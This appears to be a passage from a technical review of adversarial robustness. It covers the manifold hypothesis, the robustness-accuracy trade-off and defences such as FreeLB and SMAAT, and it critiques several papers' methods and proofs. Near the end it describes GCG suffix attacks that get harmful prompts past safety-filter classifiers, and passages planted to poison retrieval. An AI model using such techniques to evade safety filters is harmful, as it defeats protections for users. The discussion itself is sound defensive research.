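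Jalal and colleagues combined the search with norm-bounded training. They started from a norm-bounded MNIST classifier, took one training step on 50 pairs, ran five more epochs of norm-bounded training, and repeated this about ten times. Accuracy against a PGD attack rose from 89.9% to 96.3% with an L2 limit of 1.5, and from 76.1% to 95.2% with a limit of 2.5.

These results need a stronger test than PGD. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered accuracy by 14 points for norm-bounded training and 22 for TRADES, but by only one for the new classifier. Such a small drop can mean that PGD is missing adversarial examples. It would also be surprising if about 500 pairs had such a large effect. With too many pairs, the classifier learned quirks of the generator and could end up guessing at random.

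The attack has had a more lasting influence. Defense-GAN, an earlier defence, replaced each input with the nearest image its generator could produce, then classified that image. Jalal and colleagues searched for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which this replacement barely changes, and reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, from 55% under the best previous attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites the Robust Manifold Defense for breaking Defense-GAN. The result also counts against a suggestion Lin's group made in reply to reviewers, to project test images onto the manifold before classifying them. Reviewers of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* gave the supporting figures no weight because the attacks had ignored the projection step.

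### Diffusion models and larger data sets

Diffusion models can produce more varied images than the StyleGAN used for On-Manifold ImageNet, but researchers have used them mainly to build attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes one that runs PGD on Stable Diffusion's latent codes and two that target face recognition, one by repainting parts of the image and the other by changing the person's make-up. Nobody seems to have repeated the DMAT experiment with a diffusion model or on the whole of ImageNet, so the detailed results on unseen attacks at high resolution still come from ten classes, one StyleGAN and one network design. In the meta-review of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, the NeurIPS area chair wrote that they did not believe the defence worked but welcomed the data set as a way to study the manifold hypothesis.

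A recent method keeps the pixel limit and discourages the attacker from leaving the manifold. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, work with data sets in which some classes have up to 100 times as many images as others. Their training attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \beta \min_z \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - G_y(z)\big\|_2^2$$

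where $\phi$ gives the activations just before the classifier's last layer, $G_y$ is a small generator of such activations for class $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than earlier methods on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy.

The penalty probably does not represent a manifold. Xian and colleagues fit each generator by minimizing the squared distance between its output for a random code and the activations of a randomly chosen image of the class. Since the code carries no information about the image, the best generator under that objective ignores the code and always returns the class average. The penalty would then keep activations near one point per class instead of a surface. A second term, which spreads the classes evenly, could account for part of the improvement.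 All the test attacks used the same kind of pixel limit as training, so the results don't show whether the method protects against fog, elastic distortion or other unseen attacks.

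## Does the manifold explain the trade-off between robustness and accuracy?

The manifold probably explains some but not all of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. Images altered off the manifold give a network more to learn, and more data can offset that. But norm-bounded training also discourages the network from using faint patterns that help it classify real images, and the resulting loss of accuracy need not disappear with more data. Nobody seems to have measured these two effects separately.

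### A task on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the trade-off can be unavoidable even with unlimited data. They prove this for an artificial task with two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

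With $p = 0.95$, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its mean is shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any single one matches the label about 51% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can shift all the weak features until they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The strong feature is too large to reverse. To do better than 95%, a classifier has to overrule the strong feature when the weak ones disagree with it, and the attacker can create that disagreement at will. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

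$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

Real images show some of the same behaviour. When Tsipras's group trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Adding weakly correlated pixels to an ordinary classifier raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with adversarial training at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

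### Does the attacker change the correct label?

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack on the artificial task changes the true label. In their two-feature version of the task, they take an input labelled +1 whose strong feature is −1. The attacker moves the weak feature from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. Both features now indicate −1, which makes −1 the more probable label, so a classifier that predicts −1 is correct under their definition.

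They picked the rare case in which the strong feature is wrong, but the objection applies much more widely. For the full task, the log odds of the two labels are

$$\log \frac{P(y=+1 \mid x)}{P(y=-1 \mid x)} = x_1 \log\frac{p}{1-p} + 2\eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

With the numbers above, the strong feature contributes about +2.9 or −2.9. After an attack on an input labelled +1, the weak features contribute −18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The original label is then less probable than the opposite label for about 99.4% of attacked inputs.

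But the definition alone rules out a trade-off for any data distribution that covers the altered inputs. The most accurate possible classifier always gives the most probable label, so it can't have any adversarial examples under this definition. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions may lead to different conclusions.

The objection succeeds for tasks in which the data distribution alone defines the correct answer, but image classification is not usually such a task. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds a faint pattern typical of cat pictures, however strongly that pattern predicts "cat" in ordinary data. Tsipras's argument still holds for image classification, provided that real images contain faint but predictive patterns of this kind.

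The trade-off in the artificial task is also hard to explain with the manifold account. The noise in the weak features spreads in every direction, so an attacker who changes only those features always produces an input that the distribution could have generated. Keeping perturbations on the manifold would therefore not remove the trade-off.

### Would more data remove the cost?

Stutz and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to pixel attacks leaving the manifold, so that the network has to learn to resist seemingly random noise patterns as well as learn the task. That should take more data, which fits their finding that norm-bounded training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many FONTS images to match ordinary training. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows with the dimension of the input. Tsipras and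 colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a classifier could be both accurate and robust in Schmidt's setting, but not in their own.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) found that robust networks generalize badly. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The network could therefore fit both clean and attacked training images.

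They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, this raised one robust method from 92.4% to 95.2% clean accuracy and from 51.4% to 55.2% robust accuracy. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so most of the gap had closed. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of robust networks by less than two points, and all of them remained more than seven points below ordinary training.

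Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. A simple shortage of data doesn't explain this pattern, because adding data should reduce a loss of accuracy caused only by that shortage. The loss might still shrink with far larger training sets. Stutz and colleagues could have tested this on FONTS, which has 960,000 training images, but they used at most 40,000.

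They also report that adding data to ordinary training reduced test error without making pixel attacks more successful, and infer that accuracy and robustness don't necessarily conflict. This is weak evidence because, for one type of network, the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every level of accuracy, so their success rate could hardly have risen.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

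Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off can't be inherent in standard image data because images of different classes are far apart. For every image, they found the nearest training image of another class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest such distance between CIFAR-10 training images was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. On SVHN it was 0.094, three times the limit, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

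If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class withstands every perturbation up to size $r$. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others. A perturbation of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the image's own class remains at least as close as any other.

The proof depends on the distance between whole classes, including every image they could contain, but Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the data sets. They acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. But samples from Tsipras's artificial task would contain no close pairs either. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ greatly in at least one of them. Among 50,000 samples, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 4 apart, roughly 70 times the attack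 size of 0.06. Yet no classifier on that task can be both highly accurate and robust. The measured separation therefore doesn't rule out the kind of trade-off that Tsipras's group describes.

### What low-dimensional structure can guarantee

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, give the manifold a more direct role. In the simplest version of their model, each input is $x = Wz$, where $z$ is a short code of $k$ numbers, $W$ is a matrix, and $x$ has $d$ numbers. The code comes from one of two Gaussian distributions, one for each label. The attacker may change the input in any direction, including off the manifold.

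The optimal classifier recovers the code from the input using $W^\dagger$, the pseudo-inverse of $W$, and ignores everything else. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore matters only through its effect on the recovered code:

$$\|W^\dagger \delta\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches a change in the code. If each number in the code affects many pixels, this factor grows with the size of the image, so an L2 attack of fixed size moves the recovered code less in larger images. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that if the factor grows fast enough, the most accurate classifier also becomes the most robust.

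The condition is harder to meet under an L-infinity limit. Changing every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation with an L2 size of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If every number in the code changes each pixel by a similar amount, the stretching factor also grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound above does not depend on image size.

The guarantee also applies only to a classifier that ignores off-manifold changes. Nothing in ordinary training makes a classifier ignore them, as the earlier example with 10,000 unused inputs showed. Javanmard and Mehrabi construct a classifier for low-dimensional data with a persistent gap between its clean and adversarial error rates. They also prove that adversarial training in the full input space can find a classifier that does well on both, even when the manifold is unknown. Their theory therefore supports training against norm-bounded attacks on low-dimensional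 data, but gives no reason to confine those attacks to the manifold.

They checked the theory on MNIST by fitting low-dimensional Gaussian models to the digits. The difference between the optimal classifier's clean and adversarial error vanished as the images became larger relative to the model's dimension. This confirms the mathematics for data that such models describe, but it does not show how closely real photographs follow them.

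### How large is the cost now?

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones in July 2026. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column includes only robust models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture.

| Data set and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches |
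|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related architecture instead of the same one. For instance, Bunzel compares the robust WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all 30 matches are exact. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also trained on extra data, which may make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it would be with equal data.

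The loss in accuracy from robustness training has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, although part of that gain comes from better architectures. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, so the figures may not reflect later progress.

### Leaving the important pixels alone

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, try to reduce the trade-off by protecting part of each training image. They use a separate robust network to find the pixels that most affect that network's answer, and protect the smallest set that accounts for half the total size of the gradient. The training attack may change only the remaining pixels, while the attacker at test time can change all of them. The table gives percentage accuracy, with robust accuracy measured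 by AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Data set and network | Ordinary, clean | Norm-bounded, clean | Norm-bounded, robust | Protected pixels, clean | Protected pixels, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.7 | 74.4 | 28.4 | 82.3 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 86.1 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 70.9 | 54.0 | 14.8 | 59.0 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 17.2 | 63.9 | 13.0 |
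| 200 bird species, DenseNet-121 | 76.9 | 37.4 | 5.7 | 63.3 | 1.7 |

Clean accuracy rose in every row, but robust accuracy fell in all except the first. The norm-bounded ResNet-18 in that row is a weak baseline, well below Lau and colleagues' norm-bounded CIFAR-10 network on both measures. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, protecting pixels raised robust accuracy from 80.1% to 81.3% at 1/255, but gave no advantage at 2/255.

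Training against a smaller perturbation could have a similar effect, but Redgrave and Czajka did not test that. They argue that small perturbations matter more because people overlook them. In their survey of 330 people, participants recognized the alteration in more than 80% of images altered at 8/255. But noticing an alteration doesn't make the classifier's answer right, and many systems work without anyone checking the images.

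Maps drawn by people gave a better balance on the bird pictures. With DenseNet-121, they led to 58.3% clean and 6.7% robust accuracy, both higher than with norm-bounded training. An existing method that trains on images altered just enough to fool the network scored higher on both, at 60.7% and 7.8%.

The method does not keep images on the manifold, since a sharp bird against adversarial noise is not a natural photograph. Its results fit Tsipras's explanation better than the manifold one. Leaving the important pixels unaltered lets the network learn useful but fragile patterns there, which raise accuracy but which an attacker can exploit.

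### A proof that keeps the attacker near the data

The manifold penalty that Xian and colleagues published in May 2026 comes closer to testing the manifold account. On their most unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the full method reached 62.3% clean accuracy and 34.6% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% and 25.9% for the baseline.

The penalty alone raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs, and robust accuracy by 1.7. Spreading the classes evenly raised them by 0.4 and 2.7. Together the two changes added 6.2 and 8.7 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects, and Xian and colleagues don't explain why. Another of their tables gives 31.5% robust accuracy for the same method and class imbalance. They also don't report results for an ordinarily trained network, so we can't tell how much clean accuracy is still lost to robustness training.

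They offer a proof that training with the penalty controls the robust risk, which is the average worst-case loss under the pixel attack:

$$R_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; R_{\text{penalized}} + O(1/\lambda)$$

Here $R_{\text{penalized}}$ is the training objective and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The proof splits the robust risk into a part from altered images near the manifold and a part from altered images far from it. It bounds the second part by $\rho\,\ell_{\max}$, where $\rho$ is the small share of real data far from the manifold and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss.

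This step is wrong because an attacker may be able to move every image off the manifold, even if no real image lies there. The robust risk averages over real images, but for each one it counts the worst altered version within the limit. In the earlier linear example, all the data lie exactly on a line, so $\rho = 0$, but changes slightly larger than 0.012 in each coordinate fool the classifier on every input. The proof would give 0 for the off-manifold part of the error rate, when the true value is 100%.

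The proof also changes the sign of the penalty. Training subtracts $\lambda d$ from the attacker's objective, where $d$ is the distance from the manifold, but the proof adds it. With the added term, the inequality holds trivially, because the objective can never be smaller than the robust risk. With the subtracted term, an altered image at distance $d \le C$ satisfies only

$$\ell \;=\; (\ell - \lambda d) + \lambda d \;\le\; R(x) + \lambda C$$

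where $R(x)$ is the largest penalized loss for that image. The error term now grows with $\lambda$ instead of shrinking. In the linear example, with the inputs themselves standing in for activations, a very large $\lambda$ keeps the training attack on the line, where small changes cause no errors. The penalized error rate is then 0, while the pixel attack still succeeds every time. The theorem therefore fails for the objective that Xian and colleagues actually train on. Their measured gains may still be real, but the proof gives no reason to expect robustness off the manifold.

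### How much of the cost comes from leaving the manifold?

The manifold account best explains why norm-bounded training needs more data. The FONTS result and the large gaps between training and test accuracy in Yang's experiments support this. Better ways of preventing overfitting should reduce this part of the trade-off, as dropout did on SVHN.

The manifold does not explain why accuracy should fall when a network stops using faint patterns that are present in real images. Those patterns help classify clean data, so a network that ignores them loses information even if it resists noise perfectly. The experiment with mislabelled dogs and cats described earlier shows that ordinary networks can classify real images using such patterns. It is still unknown how much accuracy depends on them once a network has enough data to learn the more robust patterns well.

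Adding on-manifold examples can offset the clean accuracy lost to robustness training, but that doesn't show why the loss occurs, since useful extra training images would help whatever the cause. A more direct test would be to train on all 960,000 FONTS images and see whether norm-bounded training matches the accuracy of ordinary training. Any gap that remained as the data increased would be hard to attribute to the extra examples needed to learn off-manifold noise. Text encoders often lose no accuracy from robustness training, so the size of the trade-off must also depend on the kind of data and model.

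## Do text classifiers follow the same pattern?

Text classifiers only partly follow the image pattern. Word-substitution attacks move a classifier's final activations away from those of ordinary texts, much as pixel attacks move images off the manifold. Training against perturbations of those activations can make a classifier far more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. But it isn't clear that the robustness comes from perturbations that leave the manifold, or that accuracy is preserved because other perturbations stay on it.

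### What "on-manifold" means for text

A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. BERT has about 30,000 tokens and turns each into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Almost all points in that 768-dimensional space match no token, so a small step from the embedding of "film" leads to a point that no text can produce rather than to the embedding of "movie".

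Text made of real tokens can still be unrealistic. Some attacks append unrelated word fragments to a prompt, which no one would write. An edit can also keep a text fluent but change its meaning. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review gives a natural review with a different correct label. Synonym attacks such as TextFooler avoid most of these problems, though some of their substitutions may still change the correct label.

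In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) looked for a manifold in the model's activations rather than in the sentences themselves, because text is discrete. BERT places a special token before each text, and the classifier bases its decision on that token's last-layer activation vector, which summarizes the whole text. Nguyen and Luu assume that the summary vectors of natural texts lie on a low-dimensional manifold made up of separate clusters.

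This changes what "off-manifold" means. An activation is reachable if at least one real input would produce it, and typical if it is similar to the activations of ordinary texts. Any text produces a reachable activation, but an odd text may produce one that isn't typical. Perturbing an activation directly may produce one that is neither reachable nor typical.

### FreeLB and the accuracy puzzle

The best-known form of adversarial training for text classifiers perturbs the word embeddings. Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *FreeLB* (2019) to improve accuracy on new data, not security. For a text with embeddings $X$ and label $y$, FreeLB takes $K$ steps of gradient ascent on a perturbation $\delta$. Each step also yields a gradient for the model's parameters $\theta$, at almost no extra cost. FreeLB collects these and makes one update with their average:

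$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big)$$

The model therefore learns from the perturbation at each step, not only the last and most damaging one. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB as a baseline, with three steps and perturbation limits between 0.15 and 0.6.

FreeLB raised accuracy on several language-understanding benchmarks, whereas adversarial training usually lowers the accuracy of image classifiers. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) reports that an improved variant, FreeLB++, raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points on AGNEWS, a set of news items in four topics. FreeLB++ also resisted word substitutions better than defences published years after FreeLB.

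Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) try to explain this difference in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*. They describe adversarial training as making image models more robust but less accurate, and as giving encoders limited robustness with little loss of accuracy. An encoder, such as BERT, reads a whole text and represents it in numbers, while a decoder, such as LLaMA-2, generates text one token at a time. The first version of the paper, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), illustrates the contrast with gains in robust accuracy of about 40 points on CIFAR-10 (images) and about 10 on AGNEWS (news text).

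The two gains are not directly comparable. Image researchers usually train and test against the same kind of pixel attack, while FreeLB trains on shifted embeddings and is tested on substituted words. The AGNEWS figure therefore measures transfer to another attack. Image models also do much worse against attacks they were not trained on. Lin and colleagues' norm-bounded network, for example, was far less accurate under the JPEG attack than under the pixel attack used in its training. Some of the puzzle may disappear if both kinds of model are tested on unfamiliar attacks.

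### Intrinsic dimension, layer by layer

Altinisik and colleagues start from the idea that off-manifold examples improve robustness and on-manifold examples improve accuracy on new data. They then ask which kind an attack produces in each layer. A perturbation is more likely to stay on the manifold if the activations of ordinary inputs vary in many of the layer's dimensions, while nearly any perturbation leaves it if they vary in only a few. Haldar and colleagues' theory of the dimension gap uses similar geometry.

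To estimate the intrinsic dimension, they use a method called TwoNN. For each data point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the data have intrinsic dimension $I$ and are spread evenly at small scales, this ratio $\mu$ follows

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-I}, \qquad \hat{I} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

where $\hat{I}$ is the standard estimate from $N$ points. On a two-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions this happens for only about one point in a thousand. Altinisik and colleagues divide the estimate by the number of dimensions in the layer to get a normalized intrinsic dimension.

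TwoNN gives the dimension of the data but doesn't show whether a particular adversarial example lies on the manifold. For that they use the projection error. They compute the principal components of a layer's activations on training data and keep the first $k$, enough to reconstruct those activations to within a chosen error. For an activation $h$, rescaled to zero mean and unit variance, the error is

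$$e(h) = h - U_k U_k^\top h$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the components they kept. A large error means that $h$ has moved in directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary.

In the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, the normalized dimension fell from the first layer to the last, while the projection error of adversarial texts rose. In three image models and three decoders, the trends were broadly the opposite. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that perturbing the first layer mostly produces on-manifold examples in encoders and off-manifold examples in image models and decoders, which would explain why the effects on accuracy and robustness differ.

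The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The researchers measured projection errors for texts altered by TextFooler, not for the perturbed embeddings that FreeLB trains on. Those embeddings match no sequence of words, so they are off-manifold in the input space almost by definition. For BERT, the researchers also measured only the activation of the special token, which starts out identical for every text and picks up information about the words layer by layer. A word substitution therefore has little effect on it in the early layers, and some of the rise in projection error would appear whatever the shape of the manifold. This can't account for the whole contrast, however, because two of the image models use the same kind of token and their errors were highest in the early layers (though not the very first).

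The attacks also differed between model families: TextFooler for encoders, PGD for image models, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to append to a prompt, for decoders. The decoders' manifold came from HelpSteer, a set of ordinary requests to chat assistants, but the attacked texts were harmful requests, which may have been far from that manifold even before the attack changed them.

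Normalization complicates the result for VGG-13, an image network whose layers vary in size. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the standard version's first layer outputs 65,536 numbers and its last convolutional layer outputs 2,048, so the normalized value would rise 32-fold even if the intrinsic dimension were the same in both. BERT's layers all have the same width, so its trend doesn't have this problem, but the practical effect may be small. If the intrinsic dimension fell from 40 to 10 in a layer with 768 dimensions, the share of a random perturbation's squared length that lies off the manifold would rise only from about 95% to 99%.

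Principal components also describe a curved manifold only crudely. A curve that winds through 50 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but reconstructing it may take 50 components, and most combinations of those components lie far from it. Altinisik and colleagues call this kind of approximation "overly simplistic" when they explain why their training method doesn't use it.

### SMAAT

Their method, Scalable Manifold-Aware Adversarial Training (SMAAT), perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. With $h(x)$ for the activation in that layer and $g_\theta$ for the rest of the network, the objective is

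$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

This formula does not require $\delta$ to leave the manifold. SMAAT relies on the choice of layer to make that likely. In BERT and RoBERTa, the chosen layer is the last, so the attack changes the summary vector just before it enters the classifier. The search for $\delta$ then needs no gradients from the layers below, which saves computation. The 2025 version reports a saving of 25–33% of GPU time, whereas the 2024 version reports that SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the time of standard adversarial training, a much larger saving.

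The tests used news items from AGNEWS, film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Three attacks replaced words with synonyms or with words that fit the context. They could change up to 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a review, and the altered text had to score as similar in meaning to the original on an automatic measure. The table shows accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy averaged over the three attacks.

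| Model and data | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust | FreeLB++, clean | FreeLB++, robust | SMAAT, clean | SMAAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AGNEWS | 94.5 | 34.2 | 95.1 | 47.1 | 94.6 | 73.5 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2 | 8.7 | 93.2 | 32.6 | 92.2 | 67.4 |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0 | 8.0 | 95.6 | 10.6 | 97.0 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, AGNEWS | 94.7 | 30.5 | 95.6 | 55.8 | 94.6 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0 | 3.8 | 94.3 | 18.1 | 93.5 | 72.9 |
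| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9 | 15.7 | 97.0 | 39.9 | 98.0 | 82.6 |

FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy in four of the six cases and lowered it on Yelp. It raised robust accuracy by 3 to 25 points, so "limited" fits the smaller gains better than the larger ones. SMAAT raised robust accuracy by 39 to 69 points and never lowered clean accuracy by more than half a point.

Gains this large need checking against other attacks. All three word attacks use the classifier's confidence to choose which words to replace. If retraining made the classifier almost completely confident about every text, the attacks would have little to guide them and could miss many substitutions that would fool it. AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of altered and human-written difficult texts, avoids this problem because its texts don't depend on the classifier under test. On four of its data sets, BERT averaged 39.5% with ordinary training,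 42.5% with FreeLB++ and 45.1% with SMAAT. RoBERTa averaged 27.5%, 37.1% and 39.6%. SMAAT still did best, but it beat FreeLB++ by only about 2.5 points. AdvGLUE covers different tasks and more varied alterations, which could also explain the smaller advantage. A more direct check would be to test the SMAAT classifier on the same altered reviews that fooled the original one.

### Safety filters and document search

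Altinisik and colleagues also tested SMAAT on safety filters, small classifiers that check whether prompts to a chat model are harmful. GCG generated a separate 20-token suffix for each harmful prompt and each filter. The table shows the percentage of attacked prompts that the filter still recognized as harmful. AdvBench supplied 640 training prompts, and HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset, supplied about 88,000. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

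| Data and filter | Ordinary training | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, BERT | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AdvBench, RoBERTa | 0 | 0 | 99.2 |
| AdvBench, DistilBERT | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| HH-RLHF, BERT | 26.4 | 48.5 | 51.6 |
| HH-RLHF, RoBERTa | 0.3 | 34.0 | 96.8 |
| HH-RLHF, DistilBERT | 6.5 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

The jump from 0 to 100% on AdvBench is hard to interpret. GCG follows gradients, as PGD does, so it may have failed because the filter was overconfident, and a better search might succeed. A filter could also score 100% by treating every strange suffix as harmful. That would cause false alarms on harmless prompts with similar suffixes, which attacking only harmful prompts doesn't test. On HH-RLHF, SMAAT beat FreeLB++ by a wide margin for RoBERTa but by only 3 to 5 points for the other two filters. The dimension account doesn't obviously predict this difference.

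A test on document search fits the account better, since perturbing the last layer (SMAAT) helped more under attack, while perturbing the first layer (FreeLB++) helped more on clean data. The model retrieves passages that may answer a question, and the attacker plants passages designed to rank highly. With 50 planted passages, the top ten results contained none of them for 26.1% of questions after ordinary training, 51.7% after FreeLB++ and 85.7% after SMAAT. Without an attack, FreeLB++ raised recall in the top ten results from 36.4% to 39.6%, while SMAAT lowered it to 34.9%. FreeLB++ also raised the clean accuracy of the BERT and RoBERTa filters on HH-RLHF by more than three points. But on GLUE, a set of general language tasks, SMAAT matched or slightly exceeded FreeLB++ in clean accuracy.

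### Is intrinsic dimension the cause?

SMAAT and FreeLB++ perturb layers of different dimension, but they also train different parts of the network. FreeLB++ retrains all of it. For the topic and sentiment classifiers, SMAAT froze every layer below the perturbed one, so each text's summary vector stayed the same and only the classifier on top could change. That alone could explain why clean accuracy hardly moved. Altinisik and colleagues also chose the perturbation limit separately for each model and data set, and on IMDB it was 0.8 for BERT and 0.03 for RoBERTa.

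Training only the top of the network suggests a simpler explanation for the robustness. BERT's classifier is usually a single linear layer, which for two classes ($y = \pm 1$) gives the score $w^\top h + b$. Under an L2 limit, the worst perturbation of the summary vector $h$ lowers the correct score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, so SMAAT would minimize

$$\ell\big(y(w^\top h + b) - \epsilon \|w\|_2\big)$$

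where $\ell$ falls as its argument rises. This favours a boundary at least $\epsilon$ away from the summary vectors of both classes. Such a boundary protects against any change of words that moves the vector by less than that distance, whether the vector stays on the manifold or leaves it. The explanation makes no use of intrinsic dimension.

Training BERT with perturbations at different depths doesn't establish whether text classifiers follow the same pattern. On Yelp, robustness to TextFooler rose steadily as Altinisik and colleagues moved the perturbation from the embeddings to the twelfth layer, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Dimension fell as the perturbation moved deeper, but the perturbed layer also came closer to the output, and a perturbation of a given size may have a different effect in each layer.

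Comparing model families is more informative because it can separate the effect of dimension from that of depth. Perturbing only the last layer during training gave an image transformer on CIFAR-10 and LLaMA-2 on a sentiment task about the same robustness as ordinary training. In their ICML presentation, Altinisik and colleagues report that across the layers of BERT, LLaMA-2 and the image network VGG, lower dimension was associated with better robustness and higher dimension with better accuracy. Late layers work best in BERT and early layers in LLaMA-2 and VGG, which depth alone can't explain.

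Another plausible reason for the image models' result is that a perturbation of the first layer closely resembles the pixel attack used in the test, and a pixel attack can move the final activations much farther than a few synonyms can. LLaMA-2 is harder to explain this way because its inputs are also text, but its training also differed from BERT's. The researchers stored its weights in 8-bit form and trained a small set of added parameters. The result therefore supports the dimension account but doesn't isolate dimension as the cause. Other work, covered in the next section, has made decoders more robust by perturbing several layers at once.

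Results for ASCC, an older defence, count more directly against the claim that on-manifold examples preserve accuracy. ASCC limits each perturbed embedding to weighted averages of a word's synonyms and adds a penalty that pushes it towards an actual word, so its perturbations should be closer to real text than FreeLB's. Yet in Nguyen and Luu's comparison, ASCC lowered clean accuracy for all nine combinations of model and data set, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. Staying close to real words was therefore not enough to preserve accuracy, although ASCC differs from FreeLB in other ways and a list of synonyms can include words that don't fit the context.

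### Projecting texts back to the manifold

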